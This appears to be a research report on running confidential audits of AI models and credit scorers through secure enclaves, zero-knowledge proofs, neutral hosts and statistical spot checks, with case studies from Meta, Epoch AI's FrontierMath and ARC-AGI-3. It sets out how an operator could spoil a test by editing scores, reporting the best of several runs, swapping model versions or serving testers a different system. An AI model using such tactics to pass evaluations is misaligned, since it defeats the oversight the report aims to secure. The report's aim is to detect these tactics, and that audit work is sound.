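A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a sealed-off area of a computer. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so even the owner of the machine can't normally read or alter it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a key for signing messages. The manufacturer also issues certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

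When an enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of software as it loads, then signs the hashes to produce the attestation. A hash doesn't reveal what a program does, so the regulator also needs to know which program the hash belongs to. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) solve this with public source code and reproducible builds, so anyone who builds the program from its source gets an identical file with the same hash.

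Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, set out a protocol for testing AI models in this way. Adapted to the credit test, it has six steps:

1. The regulator and the lender agree on a test program, which feeds each application to the scorer under fixed settings and calculates the 1,000 gaps. Each side commits to its own file.
2. One of them starts an enclave containing the program. The enclave creates a new encryption key, and the chip signs an attestation that covers both the program and the key.
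3. Both sides check the chip's signature and compare the program's hash with the one they expect.
4. The lender encrypts its scorer for the enclave and sends it in. The regulator does the same with its applications.
5. The program checks that both files match their commitments, then runs the test.
6. The enclave releases the agreed result, along with an attestation that ties it to the hashes of the scorer, the applications and the program. It then shuts down and erases its memory.

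The agreed result might be all 1,000 gaps, or only the number of gaps above 10 points. The lender never sees the applications, and the regulator never sees the scorer. In the version Trask and colleagues describe, whoever starts the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power over the run.

### Trials with language models

Schnabl and colleagues tried their protocol on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, which they compressed to fit into the enclave's memory. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their enclaves, which Amazon supplies, ran on ordinary processors, so the model produced only 1.84 tokens a second. The uncompressed model produced 202 a second on a graphics processor (GPU) without an enclave. At their prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the 12 cents they cost on the GPU. Most of the difference came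 from the type of processor. On the same number of ordinary processor cores without an enclave, the compressed model produced 2.04 tokens a second, so the enclave itself slowed it by about 10%.

Nvidia's H100, the first GPU with this kind of protection, removed most of that penalty. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial on H100s. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for private data analysis, conducted it with staff from Anthropic and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute. They ran GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a biology dataset. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on a call. Moving the files and computing the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

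OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that neither side had real secrets at stake in that trial. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced trials in which both sides did. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on a single H100 with 80 GB of memory. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested it with prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. The prompts came from a reserve that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never shown to any model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own confidential prompts. Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses, and the testers couldn't see the model's weights.

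These trials showed that a large company would put a commercial model through such a test. They provide less evidence about cost, because Trask and colleagues do not report the number of prompts or the running time. Their overhead figure of less than 5% comes from a 2023 Nvidia article.

The trials also fell short of the full design. The code that runs a commercial model is often secret too, but both sides are supposed to know what the enclave will run. Trask and colleagues' solution lets each side black out parts of its code, while software checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers. None of these operations can send data out of the enclave, so the hidden code can't leak the prompts, but it could still calculate something other than what the tester expects. In the Gemini trial, the team couldn't apply this check to all of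 Google's code, because rewriting it with only public components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted it.

### Speed on larger models

The largest model in these trials is GLM-5.1, with about 744 billion parameters. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran it in an enclave with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. The protection added 6.7% to the running time in ordinary use and about 33% when the testers also recorded the model's internal activity. The 6.7% figure is the relevant one for black-box tests, which need only ordinary use. The account comes from Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclave.

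Other measurements differ widely. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found an overhead below 7% for typical queries on H100-generation chips. On the newer B200, Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that a correctly configured system lost only a few per cent of its speed. But Phala, a secure-computing company, measured losses on Nvidia's B300 of 13–22% for models that use all their parameters for every token, and up to 25% for models that use only some of them.

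The penalty arises mainly because encryption slows traffic between the main processor and the GPU, while the GPU's own calculations run at nearly full speed. As GPUs get faster, this traffic takes up a larger share of the total time. Even so, losing 25% of the speed would turn a three-hour test into a four-hour one, which a regulator could easily accept. A credit scorer wouldn't normally need a GPU.

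Model size is a bigger obstacle. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, current secure hardware is typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Trask and colleagues plan to spread such models across many protected machines but have not done so yet.

People's time is also expensive. Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck, ahead of computing. Charnock and colleagues point out that enclaves have required all parties to be online at once. For a single test of 2,000 applications, a lender might well spend more on lawyers and engineers than an ordinary mediator would cost. If the lender reused the same program after every update to its scorer, much of that work would carry over.

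### Weak points of secure hardware

With an enclave, the regulator has to trust the chip's manufacturer. If the manufacturer mishandled its certification keys, or someone extracted a chip's secrets, an attacker could forge attestations. Trask and colleagues reply that the cloud provider would have to collude with the manufacturer to break the guarantees, and that the two have little reason to do so. But Trask and colleagues accept that the Gemini trial required more trust in Google, because Google owned the model, provided the cloud and ran the services that signed and verified the attestations.

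Attackers may also bypass the encryption. Some attacks infer secrets from traces such as the timing of a computation, and others tamper with the machine physically. Secure hardware typically gives limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. That is a concern here because the lender may own the machine and have the most to gain from a false result.

Ordinary software bugs can be just as serious. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's review of a system that uses enclaves to process private messages with AI. The reviewers found 28 issues, including eight severe ones that attackers could have used to bypass the system's privacy guarantees. The article also explains how the noteworthy issues were resolved.

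Developers have several replies. An attestation reveals which version of the chip's internal software is running, so a regulator can reject chips that lack the latest fixes. Nobody outside the manufacturer can inspect the lowest layers of that software, but every customer gets the same ones, so the lender can't have a special version made for one test. Schnabl and colleagues add that the parties could repeat a test on chips from several manufacturers. A false result would then have to get past all of them, but a flaw in any one chip could expose both sides' secrets.

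For the credit test, these protections would probably be enough. A dishonest technician can change 20 scores in a spreadsheet in a minute, but to forge an attestation they would have to break into a chip or find a serious bug in a program that the regulator has approved. Governments checking each other face a harder problem. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that attestations alone are unlikely to be enough when a hostile state controls the data centre.

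### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) lists three requirements. An honest prover can always convince the verifier. A prover who convinces the verifier must really have the secret information. And the verifier learns nothing except that such information exists. In the credit test, the secret is the set of numbers, *W*, that the scorer learned from past loans. Having published the hash *h*, the lender proves for each application *x* and score *y* that it knows a *W* for which

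*H*(*W*) = *h* and *S*(*x*, *W*, *c*) = *y*,

where *H* is the hash function, *S* is the scoring calculation and *c* is the agreed settings.

To do this, the lender's software breaks the calculation into small steps and writes each one as equations and limits on the numbers. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) explains how this works for division. To prove that 17 divided by 5, rounded down, is 3, the prover supplies the remainder, 2. The verifier checks that 17 = 5 × 3 + 2 and that the remainder is at least 0 and less than 5. A real proof does this for up to millions of steps while keeping the numbers hidden, and compresses everything into a short file called a zk-SNARK.

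South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built a system that does this for many kinds of model. Their software converts the model into equations and creates one key for making proofs and another for checking them. The operator then runs the queries as usual and makes a proof for each output. The last column of the table shows their proving times multiplied by the 2,000 queries in the credit test, assuming the lender makes one proof at a time.

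| Model | Parameters | Proving time per query | Time for 2,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 30 | 0.1 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Random forest | 80 | 2.9 seconds | 1.6 hours |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 1.7 hours |
| LSTM, an older type of language model | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 19 hours |
| nanoGPT, a small modern language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 64 days |

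Proving a simple credit scorer's results is therefore feasible, though most lenders' models would be larger than these regressions and random forests. Checking proofs is much faster than producing them, and the regulator could check all 2,000 random-forest proofs in about 40 seconds. The lender could return the scores immediately and send the proofs later, which South and colleagues call "predict, then prove".

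Proving a language model's output is far more demanding. Each token needs its own proof, so a 100-token answer from nanoGPT would take more than three days to prove on one machine. The key for making the proofs took up 219 GB. GLM-5.1 has about three million times as many parameters as nanoGPT.

Those figures date from 2024, and researchers have since made proofs much faster. *AViD Workshop 2026* says real-time proofs for frontier models are increasingly plausible in the coming years. But *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) says proofs still require too much computation for models with tens of billions of parameters. For now, only enclaves, of the two methods, can handle a large language model.

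Zero-knowledge proofs have the advantage of not depending on a chip manufacturer. The systems that South and Waiwitlikhit used rely on standard cryptographic assumptions and on public parameters that someone has to generate from secret random numbers. Anyone who knew all the secrets could forge proofs, so many people contribute to the parameters, and the system stays secure as long as at least one of them destroys their share. More than 75 people or groups had contributed by the time Waiwitlikhit and colleagues wrote their paper.

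South's system reveals the general type of model the operator uses, and Waiwitlikhit's reveals the model's architecture. In South's basic design the test is also public, so the lender would see the regulator's applications. The proofs also use rounded numbers, so they apply to a slightly less precise version of the scorer. A lender that uses a cut-off score to decide approvals would have to check whether the rounding moves anyone across it.

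### Proving how a model was trained

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues go further with ZKAudit, a system in which the operator commits to its training data and finished weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An outsider can then request a calculation on the hidden data and model, and the operator returns the answer with a proof.

Tests of this approach used small image classifiers and a film recommender. Checking 1,020 flower images for copied work cost $108. Estimating where a film ranks among the recommender's choices to within 5 percentage points took 600 samples and cost $0.42. Getting within 1 point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so an estimate five times as precise needs about 25 times as many. The most expensive test, at $8,456, trained the recommender twice to see how a change would have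 affected its recommendations. Checking each proof of a training step took about 10 milliseconds or less.

A lender could use proofs like these to show that it trained its scorer on the loan records it described, or that it followed a fairness rule during training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes Confidential-PROFITT, which proves that a decision tree was trained under a fairness rule while keeping the model and the data secret. The regulator would still need to query the scorer, since a scorer trained under one fairness rule may fail a different test. ZKAudit also can't detect whether a lender altered its loan records before committing to them.

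### What a proof establishes

A valid zero-knowledge proof shows that the committed model gives these outputs for these inputs. An attestation supports the same conclusion if the chip is secure and the program does what both sides believe it does. Neither shows that the lender uses the committed model on its customers, so further checks are needed after the test.

A proof also can't make a test any better. South and colleagues warn that a developer could train a model to do well on a known benchmark and then honestly prove its excellent score. The credit test misses bias through proxies such as working hours, and a proof wouldn't expose it.

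The ways in which a mediator can spoil a run show how much depends on what the two sides commit to.

| Problem | Does a proof prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The mediator edits some scores | Yes |
| The mediator leaves out bad pairs | Yes, if the regulator insists on a proved result for every application |
| The mediator uses another version of the scorer | Yes, once the lender has committed to the right version |
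| The mediator changes the settings | Yes, if the settings are part of what the two sides agreed |
| The mediator runs the test ten times and sends the best run | Only with an extra rule |
| The scorer misreads an entry in the regulator's file | No |

Repeated runs need an extra rule because each of the ten runs could have a valid proof. If the system's answers vary, the two sides could agree in advance on the random numbers it will use, so that every run is identical. With an enclave, the regulator can instead require that each run have the regulator's approval and send its encrypted applications only once.

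Misread entries are harder to deal with. If the scorer reads "female" and "male" as the same default value, the gaps will be zero and the proof will confirm them. A design that releases only the number of large gaps would also hide how odd these zeros look. The regulator should therefore ask for the individual scores, or include a few pairs whose scores it knows should differ.

### A neutral host

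A neutral host takes the lender's scorer and the regulator's applications, runs the test on its own machines and reports the score. The test runs at normal speed and needs no special chips. But the host provides no proof, so both sides have to trust it to run the test properly and keep their files safe.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues think this is rarely practical. The host would see the company's trade secrets and would need strong security and rare expertise. Often there is no organisation that both sides trust. Companies do sometimes submit systems to a public body for testing. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, a report by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues for the US standards agency NIST, describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven AI applications. But a company can submit an application without handing over the model behind it. Trask and colleagues know of no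 developer that has given an outside evaluator an unencrypted copy of a frontier model's weights so that a benchmark could stay secret.

A credit scorer is a more realistic candidate. Its file is small, an ordinary computer can run it, and a financial regulator may already handle confidential information from lenders. The lender would still have to accept that the host's staff could copy its scorer.

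The host can remove that worry by running the test in an enclave, so that its staff can't read either file. OpenMined's 2024 trial did this, using an enclave on Microsoft's cloud instead of Anthropic's or the UK institute's own machines. Physical tampering is also much less of a concern with this arrangement, because the lender doesn't hold the hardware.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, proposes a pilot facility for tests inside secure hardware and describes three ways to set them up, each distributing trust differently. It mainly aims to let outsiders study a model's internal workings without copying its weights. The paper judges the secure hardware ready for production use, but the tools for studying the model's internals still have to be built and tested. A black-box test like the regulator's doesn't need those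 tools, because the enclave only has to take in applications and return scores.

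## Whether a tester can check that a mediated test was run faithfully

Many testers lack the engineering resources for cryptographic proof, but they can check a mediator's work in ways that take less effort. These checks work well on a system that always gives the same answer to the same query, but much less well on a language model, whose answers vary.

### Repeating a sample of the queries

Suppose the lender's technician has run the regulator's 2,000 applications and sent back the scores. The regulator picks 150 of the applications at random and asks the technician to run them again while a member of its staff watches. If the scorer always gives the same application the same score, all 150 new scores should match the old ones, and any mismatch shows that something went wrong in one of the two runs.

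If the technician altered 2% of the scores, which is 40 of them, each application the regulator draws has a 98% chance of being untouched. The chance of finding at least one altered score is therefore

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The true figure is closer to 96%, because the regulator never draws the same application twice. The regulator has to draw the sample after it receives the scores, because a technician who knew in advance which 150 applications it would pick could avoid altering those scores.

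The sample should be large enough to catch the smallest number of edits that would change the verdict. In the earlier example, where the lender fails if more than 20 pairs differ by over 10 points, a technician could turn a fail into a pass by changing 20 scores. A sample of 150 would catch this tampering only 78% of the time.

| Scores altered, out of 2,000 | Chance of catching at least one with 50 repeats | With 150 repeats | With 300 repeats |
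|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (5%) | 92% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 40 (2%) | 64% | 95% | over 99% |
| 20 (1%) | 39% | 78% | 95% |
| 2 (0.1%) | 5% | 14% | 26% |

As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of catching edits takes about 3 divided by the share of scores altered, so edits to 1% of the scores take 3 ÷ 0.01 = 300 repeats. The rule doesn't hold in close cases. If the true count were 22 bad pairs, two edits would be enough for the lender to pass, and the regulator would have to repeat about 1,550 of the 2,000 applications for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. A credit scorer takes so little computing that the regulator might as well watch the whole run. Sampling is more useful when each query takes a lot of computing.

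A matching sample shows only that the two runs agree. If the technician sent the whole file, and then the sample, to last year's version of the scorer, all 150 scores would match. They would also match if a wrong setting or a misread field affected both runs.

### Duplicates and known answers

The regulator can also run some checks without a visit by hiding them in the file, for example by adding second copies of 75 applications, scattered among the rest under different reference numbers. If the technician alters 2% of the scores without noticing the copies, each pair has a 3.9% chance of having exactly one score altered (2 × 0.02 × 0.98). Over 75 pairs, the chance of at least one mismatch is again about 95%.

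Duplicates only catch a careless cheat. Anyone who sorts the file by income and debts will quickly find the copies, and a technician who alters scores by formula may change both copies in the same way. Still, duplicates take very little effort to add, and the regulator can also use them to check whether the scorer gives consistent answers.

Resubmitting applications with known scores is a stronger check. Some of the lender's customers may have letters stating their scores, and the regulator could ask a few dozen of them for permission to resubmit their forms. If the new scores differ from those in the letters, the technician may have edited the scores, changed the settings or used another version of the scorer. Repeating the test under observation would miss the last two. But the difference could also be innocent if the lender updated its scorer after writing the letters.

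The research institute Epoch AI made a similar comparison when it tested DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese language model, on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. For data security, Epoch AI ran the model on the servers of another company, Fireworks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the model did equally well on public benchmarks whether Fireworks or DeepSeek hosted it. This is decent evidence that Fireworks was running the right model, although a small difference in performance could have gone unnoticed.

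A tester's known answers may also be wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes an update in June 2026 that corrected 135 of the benchmark's 350 problems and removed another 12, so 42% of them contained errors. A tester who relied on the earlier answers might have wrongly accused a mediator of running the test unfaithfully.

### Logs and witnesses

A complete log lists every query the system received, with the time, version, settings and output. It would show whether a technician had run the test ten times and sent only the best run. OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports state the number of attempts and retries, along with the time, tokens and money spent. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) asks for an audit trail behind every leaderboard, but this trail mostly concerns the quality of the test. It covers audit results, the unstated requirements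 behind the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of questions.

Logs also help a tester handle missing answers. Epoch AI retried failed queries to two of Google's Gemini models at least ten times, then marked any that still failed as wrong and published how many there were. For Gemini 3 Pro, there were 10 out of 290 problems. With Grok 4, network errors and timeouts affected 8 of the 48 hardest problems, and Epoch sent those straight to scoring, where they generally counted as wrong. The regulator could similarly count every missing pair as a bad one. A technician who withheld 20 of the 40 bad pairs would then gain nothing, because the count would still be 40. This rule would penalize an honest lender whose system rejects some forms, so the regulator should let the lender correct and resubmit those forms under observation.

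The operator writes the log, so a technician who can run the test ten times can probably also delete nine of the entries. The regulator can compare the log with records that are harder to change, such as a cloud provider's bills, but a credit test uses too little computing to show up in them.

A witness on site can count the runs, read the commands and copy the output file before anyone can edit it. This guards against most of the ways a mediator could spoil a run, provided the witness arrives before the first query and understands what is on the screen. But the witness still can't see which program is answering the queries. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. It describes the top two levels as not yet feasible.

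### When the system's answers vary

Checking that a mediated test was run faithfully is harder when the system can answer the same question differently each time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the leading model scored only 92.4% on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models get easy questions right every time.

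Suppose the lender's scorer also varied, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs of the same form, and reported whole numbers. About 130 of the 150 repeated scores would then differ from the originals even if no one had altered them, so a mismatch would no longer be evidence of tampering.

The regulator would have to check whether each reported score was plausible given the scores the system normally gives that form. It could have the technician run each of the 150 forms 20 times under observation, then look for reported scores more than 6 points from that form's average. An honest run would be expected to produce fewer than one of these. The check would still catch large edits, such as a 20-point change that shrinks a gap from 29 points to 9, but it couldn't distinguish a 3-point edit that shrinks a gap from 12 points to 9 from normal variation. It would also take 3,000 queries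 instead of 150.

Variation is also what makes it worth a mediator's while to report only the best of several runs. Take a language model that has a 65% chance of getting each of 1,000 questions right. Its total score varies between runs with a standard deviation of

√(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.015,

or 1.5 percentage points. The best of ten runs will on average lie 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which adds 2.3 points. The best of two adds 0.8 points and the best of a hundred adds 3.8. Real benchmarks usually vary less than this, because a model gets some questions right every time and others never. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found the same kind of selection among models, reporting that Meta privately tested 27 variants on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before it released Llama 4.

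None of the checks on individual answers would catch this, because the model produced every answer. Repeating a sample of 150 questions wouldn't help either. In this example, about 68 answers would switch between right and wrong from one run to the next, and the sample's score would have a standard deviation of nearly 4 points.

Even a full rerun is weak evidence of whether the mediator reported only its best run. If it did, the tester should expect the rerun to score 2.3 points lower, but the second of two honest runs falls at least that far below the first about one time in seven. More reruns would give the tester a good estimate of the model's true average, which may be all it needs. They still wouldn't show that the mediator had cheated, since about one honest run in sixteen scores at least 2.3 points above that average.

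The tester can do better by asking for five runs from the start and comparing their average with that of five observed runs. If the mediator had secretly made 50 runs and sent the best five, the two averages would differ by about 2.5 points. Honest runs would produce a difference that large less than once in 200 tests. The simplest precaution is to agree on the number of runs beforehand and have a witness count them.

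### Meta's studies of the 2020 US election

Meta and 17 outside social scientists tried something close to mediated testing on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Meta experimentally changed what consenting users saw, such as by showing posts in reverse chronological order instead of the order chosen by Facebook's algorithm. Its researchers and the outside scientists studied the effects on users' behaviour and political attitudes.

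Meta paid for the studies, ran the changes on its own servers and kept the raw data. The academics took no money from Meta, controlled the study design and the interpretation of the results, and publicly recorded their planned analyses in advance. For *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), one of the resulting papers, the lead authors had the final say over everything reported. Meta had publicly agreed not to approve or block papers because of their findings.

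The project also had an observer, Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He spent more than 500 hours observing its meetings, interviewed 41 people and read drafts, emails and governing documents. In an interview, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), Wagner said that the academics checked a great deal of code and could watch Meta's researchers at work through a shared screen, but that they never had the raw data on their own computers, as they normally would.

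Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model. Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds, and it did not let the academics invent new kinds of changes to the platform. Meta's own account, *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), describes the academics as fully independent, both operationally and intellectually.

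Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. In one incident that fits this description, the academics on one paper wanted data about who follows whom, and Meta declined to provide it for individual users. After the journal had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used network data, and mentioned that another team had a different kind. Even after more than 500 hours of observation, Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on a witness.

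In the like-minded sources experiment, Meta showed some users less content from people and pages that shared their politics. On 2 and 3 November 2020, the day before the election and election day, a technical fault on Meta's servers briefly let more of that content through. This error in carrying out the test is known because the published paper reports it and plots users' exposure day by day. The fault did little damage, since over the whole period like-minded content made up 36.2% of what the treated users saw and 53.7% of what the others saw. A daily record like this is a good check for any long test because it shows whether the operator is still making the agreed change.

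Andrew Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with Facebook's ordinary algorithm between 24 September and 23 December 2020. They reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower with the algorithm. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the news feed during the experiment, which Guess and colleagues had not reported in their paper. Meta meant these changes to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election, so the algorithm in the experiment was not the one Facebook ordinarily used.

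Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect from a separate set of Facebook data, in which the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. If the emergency changes caused all of that fall and did not affect the chronological feed, the ordinary algorithm's advantage would be roughly 22% instead of 41% (1 − 0.591 ÷ 0.76). The real figure could be higher or lower, because the two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently and their periods did not match exactly. A surge in election misinformation may also have hidden part of the effect.

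*We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) reports that Guess and colleagues stood by their process and results. Their paper had already cautioned, fairly, that a different ranking system might have produced different results, but that wouldn't lead a reader to suspect that the system they tested had changed partway through. *Science*, which had published the paper, ran an editorial about the issue, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* quotes Thorp, the editor-in-chief, saying that people who came to the paper needed to know of the concerns.

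The agreed system changed during the run, and the paper didn't tell readers. News reports, a congressional investigation and the separate data set revealed the problem. There is no evidence here that anyone falsified data, and Meta had an obvious reason to act against election lies besides improving a study. The public still knows little about the changes. A leaked memo that Jackson helped write for the congressional committee describes and dates 12 of the 63. On 30 November, more than three weeks before the experiment ended, Meta switched off one that demoted posts with keywords about voter fraud.

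Public registration of the analyses could not have prevented this, because it bound only the academics. Bagchi and colleagues note that platforms don't register significant changes to their algorithms, so a company that knows it is under study could change its system to look better. In the credit test, the regulator should have the lender freeze the scorer until the run ends, or report every change with its date.

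### The faulty data from Social Science One

Facebook had earlier shared data through Social Science One, an organisation that arranges partnerships between academics and companies. *A Call for a Public Health Agenda for Social Media Research* describes the organisation as a promising model for dealing with obstacles such as privacy and trade secrets. The New York Times reported in September 2021 that a data set Facebook had given to the academics left out about half of Facebook's US users. These were people whose political leanings Facebook could not identify, so the data made the user base look more political than it was. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error.

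An Italian researcher, Fabio Giglietto, found the fault when he compared the data with a report Facebook had published on widely viewed content and the numbers didn't match. Repeating a random sample of the calculations would not have revealed the fault, because the same half of the users would have been missing each time. The regulator in the credit test can similarly compare its results with any figures the lender has published, such as its approval rate, as long as the regulator's applications resemble the lender's real ones.

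Outsiders have difficulty finding such errors when the company has the only copy of the data. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* (2026) notes that academics who study other industries can often generate their own data, which they can't do with a social media platform. In *How do we get platforms to share data with independent researchers?*, Casas, Dagher and O'Loughlin (2025) argue that platforms have strong incentives to comply only partly, even where regulators require access. The Social Science One fault looks like an honest mistake, but deliberate partial compliance could look much the same from outside.

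### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the FrontierMath problems, while most rival models scored around 2%. Epoch AI had written the test but took no part in OpenAI's run. On 18 April 2025, Epoch AI published its own result for o3, about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*.

Luck can't explain a gap that large, so something about the two tests must have differed. With 180 problems in one test and 290 in the other, the standard error of the difference should be less than 4 points. Reporting the best of ten runs would have added perhaps 5 points.

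Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal harness (the software around the model) or given the model more computing time for each problem. Epoch and OpenAI also used different sets of problems. Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* that OpenAI attributed the difference in results to having tuned the released model for speed, so the two may have tested different versions.

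BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* notes that the results OpenAI published in December also included a lower score that matched Epoch's. This is evidence against deceit, although the announcement became known for the higher figure. The case looks mainly like a difference in setup that OpenAI explained poorly. The discrepancy came to light because Epoch had the questions and could query the released model itself. If all the evidence had come from OpenAI's own run, outsiders would have had no independent score to compare with OpenAI's.

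People had a particular reason to be suspicious because OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, owned the problems and had the solutions to most of them, and many of the mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know about these terms. Romer's *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* quotes Epoch's Glazer, who believed that OpenAI's score was legitimate but added that "we can't vouch for them until our independent evaluation is complete". This was the right position, because Epoch had not seen the run.

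Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes a partial remedy: a set of 50 problems, then in preparation, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Without the solutions, an operator can't easily train a model on them or correct the model's mistakes before handing over the results. In the credit test, the regulator can get a similar benefit by withholding its pass mark and known scores until it receives the results.

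In October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis updated another benchmark, its Intelligence Index, so that 60% of the test used private questions or held-back answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that had ranked fourth a week earlier, fell to ninth. Pearl (2026), in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated, Dealing a Major Blow*, links the drop to the practice of feeding models old test questions. Pearl also reports another explanation from the physicist Stephen Hsu, who believes that US models are stronger in mathematics and science because Chinese laboratories have not made these subjects a priority. The drop in rank fits both explanations. To find out which is right, a tester would need to compare the model's scores on old public questions and new private ones of the same difficulty.

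### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of games. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's own harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) explains that OpenAI's harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, while ARC Prize's gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it decide which notes to keep.

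The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with reasoning effort set to none, but 62.7% in the other harness at maximum effort. The 62.7% run cost $26,098, compared with $18,817 for the 99.9% run.

Both scores are accurate. The minimal harness is better for comparing models on equal terms, and OpenAI's is better for seeing what Astra can do with good support. But many people, as well as Constantin's own publication, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored in ARC Prize's harness. Readers could discover the mismatch because ARC Prize had run both versions itself and published a full table. A mediator could have returned either score without altering an answer. A tester therefore has to specify the harness and the reasoning effort as exactly as the questions, and ask for the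 full record of the run to check that the mediator used the specified settings.

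## Whether direct queries reach the system that users get

A regulator with its own API account knows what it sent and what came back. It doesn't know whether the scorer behind the account is the one that decides on customers' loans. Cen and Alur call black-box results "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice, but the lender chooses which program answers the regulator. Write *T*(*x*) for the score that application *x* gets through the tester's channel, and *L*(*x*) for the score it would get if a real customer submitted it. The guarantee holds only if

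*T*(*x*) = *L*(*x*) for every application *x*,

and the regulator sees only *T*. If the system varies its answers, both channels have to vary in the same way.

### Differences that nobody intends

The system that outsiders test can differ by accident from the one that users get. A lender may give outsiders a separate server so that they can't disturb live decisions, and then forget to update it. The live system may also include steps that the test account skips, such as a rule that rejects anyone with a recent default before the form reaches the scorer. The regulator would then measure the scorer accurately but draw the wrong conclusion about who gets a loan.

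Language models have more software around them, so more can differ. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, compared chatbots' consumer interfaces with the same companies' APIs. The two differed in whether they showed sources, which websites they cited and what kinds of source they combined in one answer. A test through the API therefore reveals little about which sources shoppers see. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of the citations in chatbots' answers about mental health, could not even confirm that a developer's API and its free product used the same model.

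Cost is another reason the two systems may differ. A company can run a large model more cheaply by storing its weights less precisely, a technique called quantisation, which slightly changes the answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, add that a company under heavy load might send requests to a less busy variant of the model. A tester who ran every query on a quiet night could then get a different variant from the one most people use during the day.

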